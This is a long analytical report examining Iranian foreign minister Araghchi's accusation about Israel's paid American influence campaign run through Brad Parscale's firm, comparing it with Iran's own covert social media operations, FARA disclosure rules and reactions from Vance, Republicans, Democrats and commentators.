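Iranian state media picked up the Wall Street Journal's investigation within seven hours. Al-Alam's *كيف تسعى 'إسرائيل' لتحسين صورتها في أميركا من خلال خطة بملايين الدولارات؟* (2026), from the state's Arabic-language news channel, calls Israel an illegitimate "entity" throughout. It also quotes Vice President Vance as accusing Israeli officials of wanting to prolong "the aggression", which is Iranian state media's term for the war and almost certainly not his. Otherwise the article keeps most of the Journal's facts, including the denials by Parscale and Salem. It even reports,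 without rebuttal, the view of Israel's allies that the campaign is needed to counter campaigns led by Iran.

The reporting was damaging enough to Israel that Iranian outlets could translate it and change the terminology, with little need to invent anything.

### Iran's fake Americans

Critics can reply to Araghchi that Iran also runs covert influence campaigns against Americans. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lists Iran, Russia and China as the three leading sources of foreign influence operations.

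In the most serious case, Iran's Revolutionary Guard hacked Trump's 2024 election campaign and tried to pass the stolen files to journalists. American intelligence officials publicly blamed Iran in August 2024, according to Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub. The Justice Department charged three members of the Guard in September. Iran's mission to the United Nations denied that Iran intended to interfere in the election.

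Microsoft found another operation the same summer and named it Storm-2035. Its four websites imitated American news outlets, and some of them took articles from real outlets and reworded them with AI. In *Iranian influence nexus* (February 2025), OpenAI reported banning five ChatGPT accounts used to write tweets and articles for Storm-2035 and an older Iranian front. One of the X accounts that published the material had 157 followers.

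Four months later, OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) described renewed activity. Someone asked ChatGPT in Persian for English and Spanish tweets, usually a dozen at a time, and posted them from accounts that claimed to belong to residents of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela. Accounts posing as Latinos in the United States wrote that Trump had promised a wall and built hatred, and that Iran's military strength had forced Washington to negotiate. A typical tweet got between 150 and 350 views and no likes, shares or replies.

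OpenAI published this a few months before Araghchi wrote that Iran does not pay people to lie on social media. The company called the link to Iran "likely" and did not name an agency. But someone was creating fake American personas twelve at a time, and whoever did that work was probably paid.

In March 2026, Meta disclosed that it had removed 294 Instagram accounts, eight Facebook accounts and two pages. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) includes a detailed case study of the operation behind them. The accounts belonged to invented people, such as an American political scientist and a women's rights activist, and several of these people had more than one AI-generated portrait. According to the cybersecurity news site The Record (2026), the accounts built relationships with American users before introducing politics. A second layer of accounts then amplified their posts.

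In *From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, 2026), Clemson researchers tied at least 62 accounts to the Revolutionary Guard. The operators posed as Latina women in Texas and California and as Scottish, English and Irish people. They wrote 59,403 original posts on X alone, The Jerusalem Post reported. According to Euronews (2026), they had spent months gathering followers with Scottish landscapes and criticism of the British government, and with posts about immigration on the American accounts. After the strikes of 28 February, they switched to pro-Iran messages.

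Meta disclosed a third network in August. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts run from Iran by people posing as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Atlanta and San Diego. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The operators connected only through American and Canadian servers and made some of their memes with AI. They also wrote to prominent politicians and news outlets proposing collaborations. A Meta spokesperson said in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) that none of these approaches succeeded, and the company rated the network's reach as "moderate".

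Araghchi and the fake accounts appealed to different Americans. His posts use the language of the America First right, but the network in Meta's August report posted anti-Republican memes, and the accounts posing as Latinos in 2025 attacked Trump over immigration. The Iranian government has reasons to appeal to both the right and the left if it wants Americans to turn against the war. It is unknown whether anyone coordinated the two efforts.

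The CSIS study looked for similar messages on Bluesky, a social network popular with American liberals. It collected 9,012 posts from March 2026 that 19 suspicious accounts had either written (a little over half) or reposted. Posts that presented the war as Israel's choice got about 20 percent more reposts than baseline posts on other subjects. Posts that played on divisions in Western countries, including those about petrol prices and cuts to food benefits, got about 41 percent more. Posts praising Iran's military and leaders got about 35 percent fewer. If Iranian officials have noticed the same pattern, it would explain why Araghchi writes much more about mortgages than about Iranian victories.

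CSIS does not claim that Iran controlled the 19 accounts. Its researchers chose them partly because they resembled Iranian operations described in earlier studies, which had reported hostility to Israel and the Trump administration as features of those operations. The accounts' hostility to both is therefore unsurprising. An American who sincerely opposed the war could have written many of the same posts.

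Iranians have also been targets. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025), from a research group at the University of Toronto, uncovered a covert, AI-assisted network that called for the overthrow of Iran's government. Its posts closely tracked Israel's air strikes on Tehran's Evin Prison in June 2025. Citizen Lab thought the most likely operator was an Israeli agency or a contractor supervised by one. Meta's August report describes a much larger network based in Israel, with 1,044 Instagram accounts and about 248,000 followers. It used AI to write comments automatically, spread anti-government messages in Iran, and aimed a few of its bots at New York's mayoral election. Meta believes a commercial firm ran the network for several clients and does not attribute it to the Israeli government.

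### The Lego videos

Iran's greatest success with foreign audiences in this war was a series of AI-made cartoons in the style of Lego. One shows an Iranian man grilling four American aircraft over a fire like kebabs, as seen in the Associated Press report *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos* (McNeil, 2026). The cartoons come from Explosive Media, a Tehran outlet that started in 2025 with Persian videos that had human presenters and drew few viewers. It switched to English and Lego-style figures on 7 March 2026.

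*Explosive Media* (2026), a report by RRM Canada, the Canadian government unit that tracks foreign influence, estimates that at least 83 million people worldwide saw one of the videos that month. The unit thinks the true number was probably nearer 200 million, because platforms kept deleting copies. The report gives no separate figure for Americans. Iranian and Russian state accounts helped launch the first video, but accounts located in those two countries supplied only about 4 million of the 83 million views. Most people saw the cartoons because others found them funny enough to share.

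These videos were plainly partisan, but Explosive Media hid its relationship with the government, presenting itself as independent and asking for donations in cryptocurrency. The Canadian unit linked it to Saeed Jalili, the supreme leader's representative on Iran's top security council, mainly because a presenter strongly resembles a member of Jalili's 2024 campaign team. The connection is plausible, but a resemblance and a shared Telegram account do not show who gave the orders.

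Better evidence came from a representative of the outlet who calls himself Mr Explosive. His team has fewer than ten people, according to his BBC interview as carried by the Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline. He admitted to the BBC that the Iranian government was a "customer", the Bangladeshi news agency UNB reported. So the Iranian government pays people for social media content aimed at foreigners. Araghchi could still say that it does not pay them to lie, since content such as a cartoon of a kebab makes no factual claim.

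Other wartime material was false. The Tehran Times, a state-controlled newspaper, published an AI-generated picture of an American radar in Qatar that Iran had supposedly destroyed.

### Critics at home

Araghchi's charge that Israel silences American critics is hard to reconcile with his own government's treatment of Iranians. During the war, the government imposed a near-total internet shutdown and allowed access only to selected, pro-government people and companies, according to a Wall Street Journal article in the Greek newspaper To Vima. On 10 March a government spokesperson said that connections would go to "those who can carry our voice further". When Araghchi wrote about American retirement accounts that month, most Iranians could not go online to answer him. Explosive Media could post every few days, which is another reason to think it had official favour.

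The practice predates the war. Mahsa Alimardani, who studies information control at the human rights organisation Witness, told PolitiFact that Iran's most consistent target is "its own population during moments of domestic unrest". During several waves of protest, including the one that ended early in 2026, the state ran campaigns to discredit demonstrators and blame foreigners for their anger. Iran International's *Iran-linked influence campaign targeted Western debate on uprising* (2026) reported that a research group called Golden Owl had identified thousands of coordinated accounts that supported the government and worked to suppress dissent. Iran International is an opposition broadcaster and Golden Owl is little known, so this finding needs more caution than those from Meta or OpenAI.

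Iran also pressures critics in the United States. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told PolitiFact that the Iranian organisations behind the online campaigns also threaten and spy on Americans of Iranian descent. No published report describes Clock Tower X doing anything similar.

### Trusting Araghchi and testing his claims

Iran's conduct makes Araghchi a hypocrite on this subject, but it does not make his accusation false. The payments to Clock Tower X appear in filings that Parscale signed, so the evidence for them does not depend on Araghchi's word.

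Iran's embassy in Austria gave readers good reason to distrust it when it posted a fake image about a real bombing. On the first day of the war, a bomb hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children, according to officials. Early investigations found that the United States was probably responsible. The embassy's picture, of a child's bloodstained backpack, turned out to be AI-generated. People who wanted to deny the bombing then pointed to the fake, and some also dismissed a genuine photograph of the burial site.

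A speaker's record matters most when listeners have no other evidence. Readers can check TIME's findings about Parscale in the magazine and the filings, regardless of who pointed them there. The claim of $500 a month rests only on Araghchi's word, as did, in July, his statement that American taxpayers' money was paying to silence critics. A sensible reader would not believe either claim without other evidence.

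Araghchi's record with American audiences is mixed. In a Fox News interview in July 2025, he said that it had "never been Iran's official position" to call for the deaths of senior American officials. *Iran Update, July 22, 2025* (Reddy, Parry and colleagues, 2025), a daily bulletin from two American research institutes that are very critical of Iran, countered that senior Iranians had repeatedly threatened to kill such officials. In the same interview, he admitted that bombing had done "serious and severe" damage to Iran's nuclear sites and that enrichment had stopped. The bulletin found this consistent with earlier assessments. Media close to the Revolutionary Guard attacked him for the admission because they thought it made Iran look weak. The admission suggests that he does not say only what suits his government.

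Araghchi had a clear motive in the war posts, since Iran would benefit if Americans stopped supporting the war. But such a motive affects which facts a speaker chooses more reliably than whether they are true. Brooking similarly described Iran's covert propaganda as "biased and covertly placed" but "rarely wholly invented". Araghchi did not need to invent an Israeli campaign, because American reporters had just documented one. Omission is the likelier fault, since he did not mention Parscale's denial or Clock Tower X's registration with the Justice Department, which made its work for Israel far easier to check than anything the fake Americans did for Iran.

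## The Israeli government's and Parscale's defence

Any government may argue its case to foreigners, and Israel has an unusually strong reason to do so. Iran runs campaigns aimed at Americans, some of them using fake personas. Israel's allies say its campaign is needed to counter Iran's and the pro-Palestinian movement, according to Ynet's summary of the Wall Street Journal's investigation. If Israel stopped, Americans would still receive Iran's messages, most of them unlabelled.

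American law permits this kind of work if the people doing it register, and Parscale registered five months before the war with Iran began. Other Trump advisers have worked for Saudi Arabia, India and Qatar, though usually for tens of thousands of dollars a month rather than Parscale's $1.5 million. Even Vance told Rogan that Israeli officials were free to try to influence US policy and that he blamed American leaders who let them succeed, Israel National News reported.

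### Parscale's answers

Parscale made most of this case himself, in remarks to three publications between March and July 2026. When the Washington Examiner asked him about the websites in March, he replied, "You didn't 'uncover' anything," saying his FARA filings already listed them. He denied running a "foreign influence campaign". He said his team was correcting "demonstrably false claims by Iran" and that its material was in line with longstanding American policy.

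Parscale's objection to the term "influence campaign" is hard to accept. The Justice Department form that Clock Tower X filed in June defines political activity as anything meant to influence officials or "any section of the public" on American policy or on a foreign government's interests. A nationwide campaign to improve Israel's image fits that definition. Parscale may have meant that an influence campaign has to be secret or dishonest, and his websites are not one in that narrower sense.

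His claim about American policy was better supported, at least in March, when the United States and Israel were bombing Iran together. That policy changed with the June memorandum, and so did the content of one of his websites, Allyvia. On 28 June, Allyvia published an article defending Trump's agreement against people who called it a retreat. Clock Tower X (2026) filed the article the same day.

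The Examiner also asked whether it was ironic for sites funded by Israel to attack foreign influence. Parscale said it was not, because he was correcting foreign disinformation. The sites have continued these attacks. Cognitura, which calls itself a research and education platform on radicalisation, has a page warning that anti-Israel activists and "foreign backed" campaigns are obstructing American AI data centres to China's advantage. Parscale's answer is reasonable as long as readers can see that a foreign government paid for the warning too, which Cognitura's readers can learn from the notice on the site.

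In July Parscale told TIME that it was ridiculous to treat every pro-Israel voice as part of a coordinated campaign. He said that Trump supporters who valued Israel had done so long before he was hired. Ynet quoted him as saying that suggesting he had to pay them was "like suggesting I have to pay the sun to rise".

Many conservatives do support Israel without being paid, so similar posts from two of them prove little. But Parscale's comparison doesn't fit his own contract well. Israel hired him because support among young conservatives was falling, and it would not have spent millions on support it expected to get anyway. Payment can also get people who already agree to post more often, or on the day the client wants. Yakoby, the influencer who spoke to TIME under his own name, took money for opinions he said he already held.

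Parscale also complained to TIME that "anonymous officials using background quotes" had made him the bogeyman. The most damaging claims about his influencers do come from people who would not give their names.

### Was it about antisemitism?

On 16 July, the morning after Vance's interview, Parscale said in a statement to the Washington Examiner that his effort had begun three years earlier because he "saw a rise in Jewish hatred, not because of any government agenda". The Examiner's *Brad Parscale pushes back on Vance's claim of Israeli influence campaign* also reports the purpose given in his filings, a nationwide campaign "to combat anti-Semitism".

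The dates are compatible with Parscale's account. Late in 2024 he flew to Israel and told officials that companies he had built or invested in were "probably the biggest thing outside Fox News" for fighting misinformation and hatred of Jews. He seems to have had a business and a cause before he found a government to pay for them. Antisemitism was also rising in the United States when he signed the contract, as Axios noted at the time. He registered in September 2025, so Israel could hardly have hired him to defend a war that started the following February.

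Once Israel was paying, though, the work had a government agenda. Under the contract, the firm's performance is measured by "sentiment movement", meaning how far it shifts people's feelings, and one acknowledged aim was to keep young conservatives supporting Israel. Much of the material has little to do with Jews. Clock Tower X's *This is how we keep America safe* (2026), an email sent on 22 April under the name "The Truth about Iran", is about dead American troops, Iran's arsenal and Iran's backers in China and Russia. It praises military strength as "America First" and mentions neither Jews nor antisemitism.

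Parscale could reply that hostility to Israel turns into hostility to Jews, so improving the country's image protects Jews. That argument is reasonable for the pages about Gaza but weak for an email praising American firepower.

### What FARA requires

Parscale's main defence is disclosure. "Everything I created and did is publicly disclosed through the FARA process," he wrote on 16 July.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 does not ban propaganda. The Justice Department regards influence work for foreign governments as legal if it is transparent, and says disclosure lets the public "understand who is really behind such influence activity", as The Dallas Express, a Texas news site, reported. An agent must register within ten days of taking on a foreign client, and before doing any work for it. The agent must also report payments twice a year and, within 48 hours of sending anything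 to the public, hand over a copy.

Clock Tower X has filed extensively with the U.S. Department of Justice, whose list shows eight individual staff registrations between mid-May and the end of July, as well as batches of emails, advertisements and web pages. The journalist Jack Poulson used these filings in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* to report the many brands under which the firm publishes. The Examiner criticised the websites but credited Parscale and Israel with a "relatively high degree of transparency" by the standards of foreign agents. The fake news sites that researchers linked to Israel's diaspora ministry in 2024 had offered no such transparency.

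The firm has not always filed promptly. The Justice Department received the batch containing the 22 April email on 29 May, more than five weeks later. Unless the firm had also filed the email earlier, it missed the 48-hour deadline by more than a month. On 2 June it filed ten batches, apparently to catch up. From 6 to 30 July it filed every second day, as the 48-hour rule would suggest. That routine began a week before TIME's article, so the publicity did not cause it.

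### Where the notice appeared

The firm's June emails have the notice about the State of Israel above the greeting and again near the end. The notice was also on all 11 websites that the Examiner reviewed. It appears on the Allies for Peace YouTube channel and on the frames of Clock Tower X's *Strong Allies. Safer America* (2026), an advertisement filed on 3 August.

Most readers may miss a notice even if it meets the legal requirement. Each site has its own name, subject and stated mission, so at first glance they look like separate organisations. Craig Holman, who studies lobbying at the consumer group Public Citizen, told the Examiner that Israel's efforts were "anything but normal lobbying activity" and that he had never heard of a lobbying interest manipulating search results before. The technique is not illegal just because it is new, but it weakens Parscale's defence because chatbot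 users may never see the notice.

Parscale's claim is weakest on the text messages. John's first text to Jessica, the mother in Alabama, did not mention Israel or Clock Tower X. Many of the texts linked to pages with the notice, so recipients who followed a link and looked carefully could find out who was behind the message. Most of the recipients Responsible Statecraft spoke to were still confused, and a student in Indiana thought he might be texting "some Israeli guy".

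The FARA lawyer the magazine consulted thought the texts themselves needed the notice if Clock Tower X was behind them. The Intercept (2026) reported that the firm's May statement confirmed this link by showing its payments to Sparkfire. By then Americans had been getting the messages for about six months. None of the firms or people in the story replied to The Intercept.

On the lawyer's reading, the texts probably broke the labelling rule. Parscale's statement that he disclosed everything is true mainly of his dealings with the Justice Department. To find that disclosure, Jessica would have had to search a government database for the name of a firm she had never heard of. Lack of space is a poor excuse, since a text that can fit an opt-out instruction can also fit "paid for by Israel". The senders more likely left out the label because it would have reduced the number of replies.

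The Journal found no nonprofit or limited liability company called Friends for Peace. The name does appear on a May printout of Fact Signal, the campaign's fact-checking site, at the foot of the page near links to eight sister sites and just above the notice about the State of Israel. This suggests that Friends for Peace is a brand name for the campaign, and one of the senders admitted to using different names for the organisation. The artist Beth Surdut, one of the recipients, looked for the group's website and could not find one.

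Parscale could have explained this to the Journal, but he only asked what counted as a real organisation. Saying that the name was a brand would have been an adequate answer, but it would have raised the question of why the texts did not name the brand's owner. Sparkfire's assurance that people take part in the conversations answers the complaint that recipients were talking to a machine. It does not address the lack of a label, and the law requires one whether a person or a program writes the message.

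Piro, another Israeli contractor, has been more open. According to The Jerusalem Post, the website of Piro's Hanover Institute, which resembles a think tank, gives Piro's FARA registration number and says that Piro works for Havas on behalf of LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency.

### What Israeli officials said

Israeli officials have mostly left Parscale to defend the campaign. The embassy in Washington did not reply to the Examiner in March. The Foreign Ministry did not respond to Axios in April or to the Journal's interview requests in July.

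No Israeli official appears to have answered Araghchi either, perhaps because they saw no advantage in giving an enemy's accusation more attention. Common Dreams reported Parscale's denials to TIME alongside Araghchi's post, but Parscale had made them before Araghchi wrote it. The part Araghchi added himself, about American taxpayers' money, went unanswered, as none of Parscale's published remarks deals with it.

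The government has been open about the wider effort. Netanyahu calls the struggle over Israel's legitimacy an "eighth front" in its wars and has said an aggressive social media campaign is a priority. Israel approved $150 million for public diplomacy in 2025, then a record. Late that year the foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, announced a 2026 budget of more than $700 million for work abroad, including efforts "to shape consciousness". Eran Shayovich, the ministry's chief of staff and Parscale's contact there, wrote on LinkedIn that earlier attempts had not been particularly successful and that "we began to fight back seriously" in the past year.

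In May 2026 Netanyahu blamed social media for Israel's lost support, telling the American television programme *60 Minutes* that the decline "correlates almost 100% with the geometric rise of social media". If social media is the cause, hiring a digital strategist makes sense. But the correlation doesn't show whether support fell because of the apps themselves or because of what people saw on them, which included a great deal of the war in Gaza. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of Israel rose from 53 to 60 percent in a single year. Americans had already been using social media heavily for well over a decade, so its growth is a weak explanation for such a sudden jump.

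The unnamed Israeli official who told TIME of the government's anger at Parscale said, "He was supposed to make things better." The official had a reason to blame the contractor, but the polls also show that opinion got worse. Opinion might have fallen further without the campaign, though nobody has produced evidence of that. The complaint is awkward for Parscale as a businessman, but it helps his defence against Araghchi, who had described an operation strong enough to bamboozle a government.

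Netanyahu raised the dispute with Vance in person when the two met alone on the evening of 28 July at Blair House, the US president's guest house in Washington. Axios' *Netanyahu confronts Vance over his criticism of Israeli government*, published two days later, reports that Netanyahu was unhappy that Vance had publicly accused him of stirring up opposition to the June memorandum. Netanyahu had opposed the agreement but had not said so publicly, hoping it would collapse on its own. Vance believed that Netanyahu was using associates and friendly media in both countries to damage him.

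A senior Israeli official said Netanyahu raised Israel's standing among Republicans and Vance's criticism of the Israeli government in a "frank and candid" conversation. One US official agreed that it was "direct", while a second called it "cordial and productive" and denied that it was confrontational. Vance's office declined to comment, and none of the officials quoted said whether Parscale's contract had come up.

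## How American politicians, commentators and other governments responded

Almost nobody answered Araghchi. Americans argued for weeks about Israel's influence campaign, but they focused on TIME's article and Vice President Vance's comments about it on a podcast released two days before Araghchi's post.

There is no known reply from the White House or the Israeli government, and no member of Congress seems to have taken up the post. They had little reason to do so, because Iranian attacks killed three American service members that same Friday, and anyone who wanted to condemn Israel's campaign could quote the American vice president instead of an enemy's foreign minister.

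### Vance's interview with Joe Rogan

Vance had a personal stake in the June memorandum because Trump had put him in charge of the negotiations. He had flown to Switzerland to advance the 14-point agreement, but it had collapsed by mid-July. Rogan released his three-hour conversation with Vance on Wednesday 15 July. A photograph in Deseret News (2026) shows Vance's motorcade leaving a gym connected with Rogan in Austin the day before, so they probably recorded it within a day of TIME's publication.

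Vance said he knew "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that some people in the Israeli government were trying to move the United States away from negotiating because they wanted to keep fighting. He said they were manipulating American opinion to prolong the war, "not towards any objective, but just indefinitely". He cited a TIME article as proof. The Jerusalem Post quotes him as saying that the article lists people who "have quite literally been paid" by a former Trump campaign figure, whom parts of the Israeli government had paid. He said many of them had attacked him dishonestly for pursuing a goal the president had set, and his response was "go to hell".

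Part of this was hardly in dispute. Reuters' *Vance says some in Israeli government sought to sway US on Iran* (2026) reported that senior Israeli officials had anonymously called the deal bad for Israel because it did not deal with Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, and had said the whole Israeli leadership agreed.

It is much harder to show that Israel paid Americans to sink the deal. TIME's sources were unnamed American officials who suspected it, so Vance was partly repeating his own colleagues' suspicions. He sees intelligence that the public does not and may have had better evidence, but he didn't mention any.

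For months, people around Vance had suspected Israel of working against him. In March CNN reported that Iran wanted to negotiate with him in particular, and his adviser Andrew Surabian called the report evidence of "a coordinated foreign propaganda op" without naming a country. Axios' *Vance's greatest challenge* (2026) quoted an administration official as saying, "It's an Israeli op against JD," but added that there was no evidence of such an operation.

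Vance did not blame the whole Israeli government. He called the Israeli ambassador "a really good guy", and the progressive site ScheerPost quotes him as saying that many in the government had supported the peace process because they saw that an endless campaign was bad for Israel. He criticised Republican hawks more harshly, saying they "attack any effort to negotiate" and had lied that the administration would give Iran $300 billion. He suggested to Rogan that defence contractors influenced them. He also blamed Iran, saying that once oil was moving through the Strait of Hormuz again, the "crazy people" running the country saw that they had lost leverage and began firing at ships.

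Vance objected to American leaders letting foreign influence campaigns affect their judgment, not to the campaigns themselves. Israel has 9 million people and the United States 330 million, so of course Israelis would try to persuade Americans, he said in remarks quoted in Jewish Insider's *Vance alleges Israeli influence campaigns ‘manipulating’ American opinion on Iran war* (2026). He said Qatar did it as well, and "frankly" he didn't even mind when Russia did. He thought Israel was better at it than most. By Vance's standard, the Israeli campaign matters only if it changed American leaders' judgment, and he named no leader whose judgment it had changed.

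### Where Vance and Araghchi differ

Vance and Araghchi cited the same article, and both said that Israelis were using a hidden campaign to keep Americans at war. They disagree about how the war began. Araghchi wrote that Israel had tried to "bamboozle" the administration into it. When Rogan asked Vance whether he thought the United States would have fought Iran without Israeli influence, Vance answered, "yes, yes I do." He said Trump believed, independently of Israel, that Iran should not have a nuclear weapon. Vance said he had been in the room for the decision, and he rejected a theory that someone had blackmailed Trump into it. ScheerPost reports the "yes" as his answer to a follow-up question about continuing the campaign, but it also reports him saying that Trump would have made the same decision regardless. Vance's complaint about the hidden campaign covers only the weeks after the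 June memorandum.

In private, Vance had come closer to Araghchi's view. According to Axios' *Vance reaches out to Jewish Republicans in Vegas speech*, he thought before the war that Netanyahu's predictions of how American military action would go were too optimistic, and he confronted Netanyahu about them after the war began. That would mean Netanyahu had oversold the war to the Americans, but not necessarily that he had meant to deceive them. These were also conversations between leaders, and had nothing to do with Parscale's websites or influencers.

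The published accounts of the interview contain nothing about American taxpayers paying for the campaign, although in June Vance had reminded Israeli critics of the billions their country receives in defence aid. He complained that people were attacking him but did not say that anyone had silenced him.

### The White House and Trump

The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, took questions about the interview on 16 July, the day before Araghchi's post. She said Trump "would certainly agree" that foreign countries try to persuade the American public, but she did not confirm the charge against Israel, according to Israel Hayom's *White House denies rift between Trump, Vance over Iran policy* (2026).

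Leavitt also had to explain why Vance was defending the talks when Trump had just called them a waste of time and had described the people on the other side as liars and scum. She said the two men had been speaking at different points in the war and were "on the exact same page". Asked about the new strikes, she blamed Iran for violating the memorandum and did not mention anyone in Israel or the United States who might have undermined it.

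Trump appears never to have commented publicly on the Israeli campaign or on Araghchi's post. His silence is understandable, since he could not have supported Vance without accusing an ally in wartime, or contradicted him without rejecting a suspicion that officials in his own administration had taken to TIME.

### Conservatives who want distance from Israel

Some of Trump's best-known supporters had already said that Israel had too much influence over him. Axios' *MAGA hawk mutiny deepens Trump's isolation on Iran* (2026) recalled that Tucker Carlson and the former congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene lost their place in the MAGA movement when the strikes began, after suggesting that Trump had abandoned "America First" for Israel's sake. Vance's charge was narrower, but his position as vice president made the subject much harder for Republicans to avoid.

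Steve Bannon has worried for some time about who supplies the opinions on conservative media. During Israel's war with Iran in June 2025, he called for an investigation into whether Fox News was dealing with foreign intelligence services or political parties, and asked, "Where are they getting their talking points?" according to the Washington Examiner's *Bannon demands Fox News investigation over alleged ‘foreign’ ties*. He offered no evidence. His later question about Parscale's role at Salem had a firmer basis, because Parscale's registration is a public record. TIME's account of influencers receiving suggested wording describes the kind of practice Bannon suspected, but no response by him to the article or to Araghchi has been found.

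Others in this camp think Americans get too little from the alliance for what they put into it. The American Conservative's *J.D. Vance Can Lead a Post-Israel America*, published in November 2025, counted Bannon and many young conservatives among those who had turned against an "unbalanced" American policy, and looked to Vance to lead them. Vance's own position is milder. He told Rogan that Israel should be an ally like France or Britain, one that Americans work with when their interests coincide and disagree with when they don't. Jewish Insider pointed out that J Street, a progressive group that lobbies on Israel, had asked in April for much the same "normal" relationship.

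Representative Thomas Massie accepted Vance's charge but distrusted his motives. He told the Washington Examiner that Vance was getting "a taste" of the paid online attacks Massie had faced. He also said Vance was putting "some daylight" between himself and a bad policy so that he could run in 2028.

The right-wing press sometimes presented TIME's findings as more certain than they were. The New American ran Kirkwood's (2026) article under a headline claiming that Parscale was running an online campaign to "deep-six" the memorandum, though TIME had reported only a suspicion that he was.

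### Pro-Israel conservatives

The podcaster Ben Shapiro gave the best-known reply. On his show the day after the interview's release, he called Vance's views on the war "incredibly ignorant". He said Vance had negotiated a bad deal and was now claiming that everyone who opposed it was "in the pay of the nefarious Israelis". Shapiro said the memorandum of understanding "died because Iran is Iran". He argued that nobody needed to be paid to oppose the deal, because anyone who had watched the Iranian government for half a century could see what would happen.

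Events support Shapiro on the main point. Iran attacked a ship in the strait about a week after the signing, and Vance himself said the United States resumed firing because of the attacks. But Shapiro exaggerated Vance's claim. Vance said that many of the people Israel had paid were attacking him, not that all his critics were paid, and he had explained the hawks' criticism differently. Iran's attacks also don't rule out that the Israeli government paid for posts against the deal.

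Not all pro-Israel Republicans rejected the memorandum. Representative Randy Fine of Florida told Israel Hayom (2026) in June that its first exchange, an open strait in return for Iranian oil sales, was "a reasonable first step". But he objected to Vance's tone, saying it was unhelpful to "speak nicer to your enemies than your friends" and that doing so raised doubts about Vance's suitability to lead. In July he said the Rogan interview had left him "very troubled", according to the Washington Examiner's *Randy Fine says JD Vance is out of step with GOP*.

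Jonathan Tobin, who edits the Jewish news service JNS, made the most severe criticism of Vance in *Vance is the variable in the partisan divide on Israel*. He wrote that Vance had "scapegoated" Israelis and their American supporters for his own failure as a negotiator, and was courting antisemitic voters on the right. He quoted the conservative writer Rod Dreher, who compared Vance's position to the legend that German generals spread in 1918 to blame Jews and socialists for losing the war.

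Tobin's comparison is harsh on Vance, who had said that many Israeli officials supported his talks. Tobin also credited Vance with rejecting the claim that would most resemble the 1918 legend, that Israel was to blame for Trump's attack on Iran. But Vance did tell a very large audience, with little proof, that a hidden, well-funded Israeli effort had worked against American peace, and some listeners were bound to infer more than he said.

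Tobin also argued that Qatar spends "exponentially more" than Israel's supporters on influence in the United States, but he gave no figures. Cleveland-Stout's ranking of known influence efforts had put Israel first, so Tobin was probably counting much more than those efforts.

Vance also drew anger for saying in the same interview that Jeffrey Epstein, the late financier and convicted sex offender, "clearly had connections" to the highest levels of Israeli and American intelligence. He then acknowledged that he had asked for documents showing a direct link and there were none. Peter King, a former Republican congressman from New York, called the remarks a "dog whistle" to an antisemitic wing of the party, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Vance’s remarks on Epstein and Israel echo conspiracy theories* (2026). Lee Smith, in the Jewish magazine Tablet, accused Vance of spreading rumours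 for which he admitted having no evidence. An unnamed White House official replied that everything Vance had said was true and anyone suggesting otherwise was acting out of "bad faith, stupidity, or both".

Vance weakened his position by discussing Israel's contract with Parscale and the theory about Epstein in the same interview. The contract is on file at the Justice Department, but the theory has no documentation and gave critics an easy reason to treat the whole interview as conspiracy talk.

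The Wall Street Journal's opinion writers also criticized Vance over the following weeks, though on broader grounds. Axios' *Pre-Trump GOP is coming for Vance* (2026) reported that they called him too self-promoting, too thin-skinned and too eager to court Carlson in columns and an unsigned editorial. The Journal's news reporters had meanwhile published the fullest investigation of the campaign Vance was complaining about.

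### Democrats and the progressive press

No prominent Democrat seems to have responded to Araghchi's post or to TIME's report. This is surprising because, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Democrats had begun attacking Trump over Israel's role in the Iran war by the spring. In April, Dorothy McAuliffe, a congressional candidate and former first lady of Virginia, commissioned a poll that asked Democratic primary voters about ending arms sales to Israel.

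Democrats may have kept quiet because Israel divides them as well. In a CNN poll in late March, 72 percent of Democrats said support for Israel was causing problems in their party, while 47 percent of Republicans said the same of theirs. Democratic socialists who wanted less military aid beat established Democrats in several primaries in New York and Colorado. But Michigan Public's *Democrats show divisions on Israel amid competitive midterm elections* (2026) noted that Ritchie Torres, an outspoken supporter of Israel, beat a socialist challenger in New York by roughly 50 points. With the midterms coming, Democratic leaders had little reason to distract from a Republican dispute by starting one in their own party. Parscale's campaign was also less of a threat to Democrats because it was aimed mostly at young conservatives.

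Progressive outlets covered the story as one about a double standard. Only one of them, Common Dreams, covered the post itself, writing that Araghchi had accused the president of overlooking a campaign by "one of his longtime allies". It repeated the charge about taxpayers' money without examining it. ScheerPost focused on Vance's interview, which it considered one of the clearest cases of a sitting vice president accusing parts of an allied government of trying to prolong a war. At the end of July, the progressive news programme Democracy Now! (2026) reported Drop Site News's findings on chatbots under a headline that mentioned Gaza rather than Iran.

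### Analysts hostile to Tehran

American critics of the Iranian government mostly ignored Araghchi and argued with Vance. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, publishes a daily digest of news and commentary. The Iran section for 17 July does not mention Araghchi's post, though the editors may have finished work before they saw the post. The editors did include an editorial about the Vance interview, in which the Jerusalem Post warned Israel's leaders to stop playing down an American habit of "blaming Israel for getting the US entangled in Iran".

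The same digest quotes Tom Rogan, a Washington Examiner columnist, who wrote that foreign governments increasingly saw Iran as the obstacle to peace, including its main trading partners, China and India, which wanted cheaper energy. Fair Observer's 30 July commentary *For JD Vance, Blaming Israel Is Easier Than Admitting Iran Won* (2026) argued that if Iranian hardliners undermined the deal almost immediately, as Vance's own account implied, then the Israelis who had doubted Iran's commitment were right. This is a good answer to the claim that Israel wrecked the deal, but it doesn't address whether Israel paid people to attack it.

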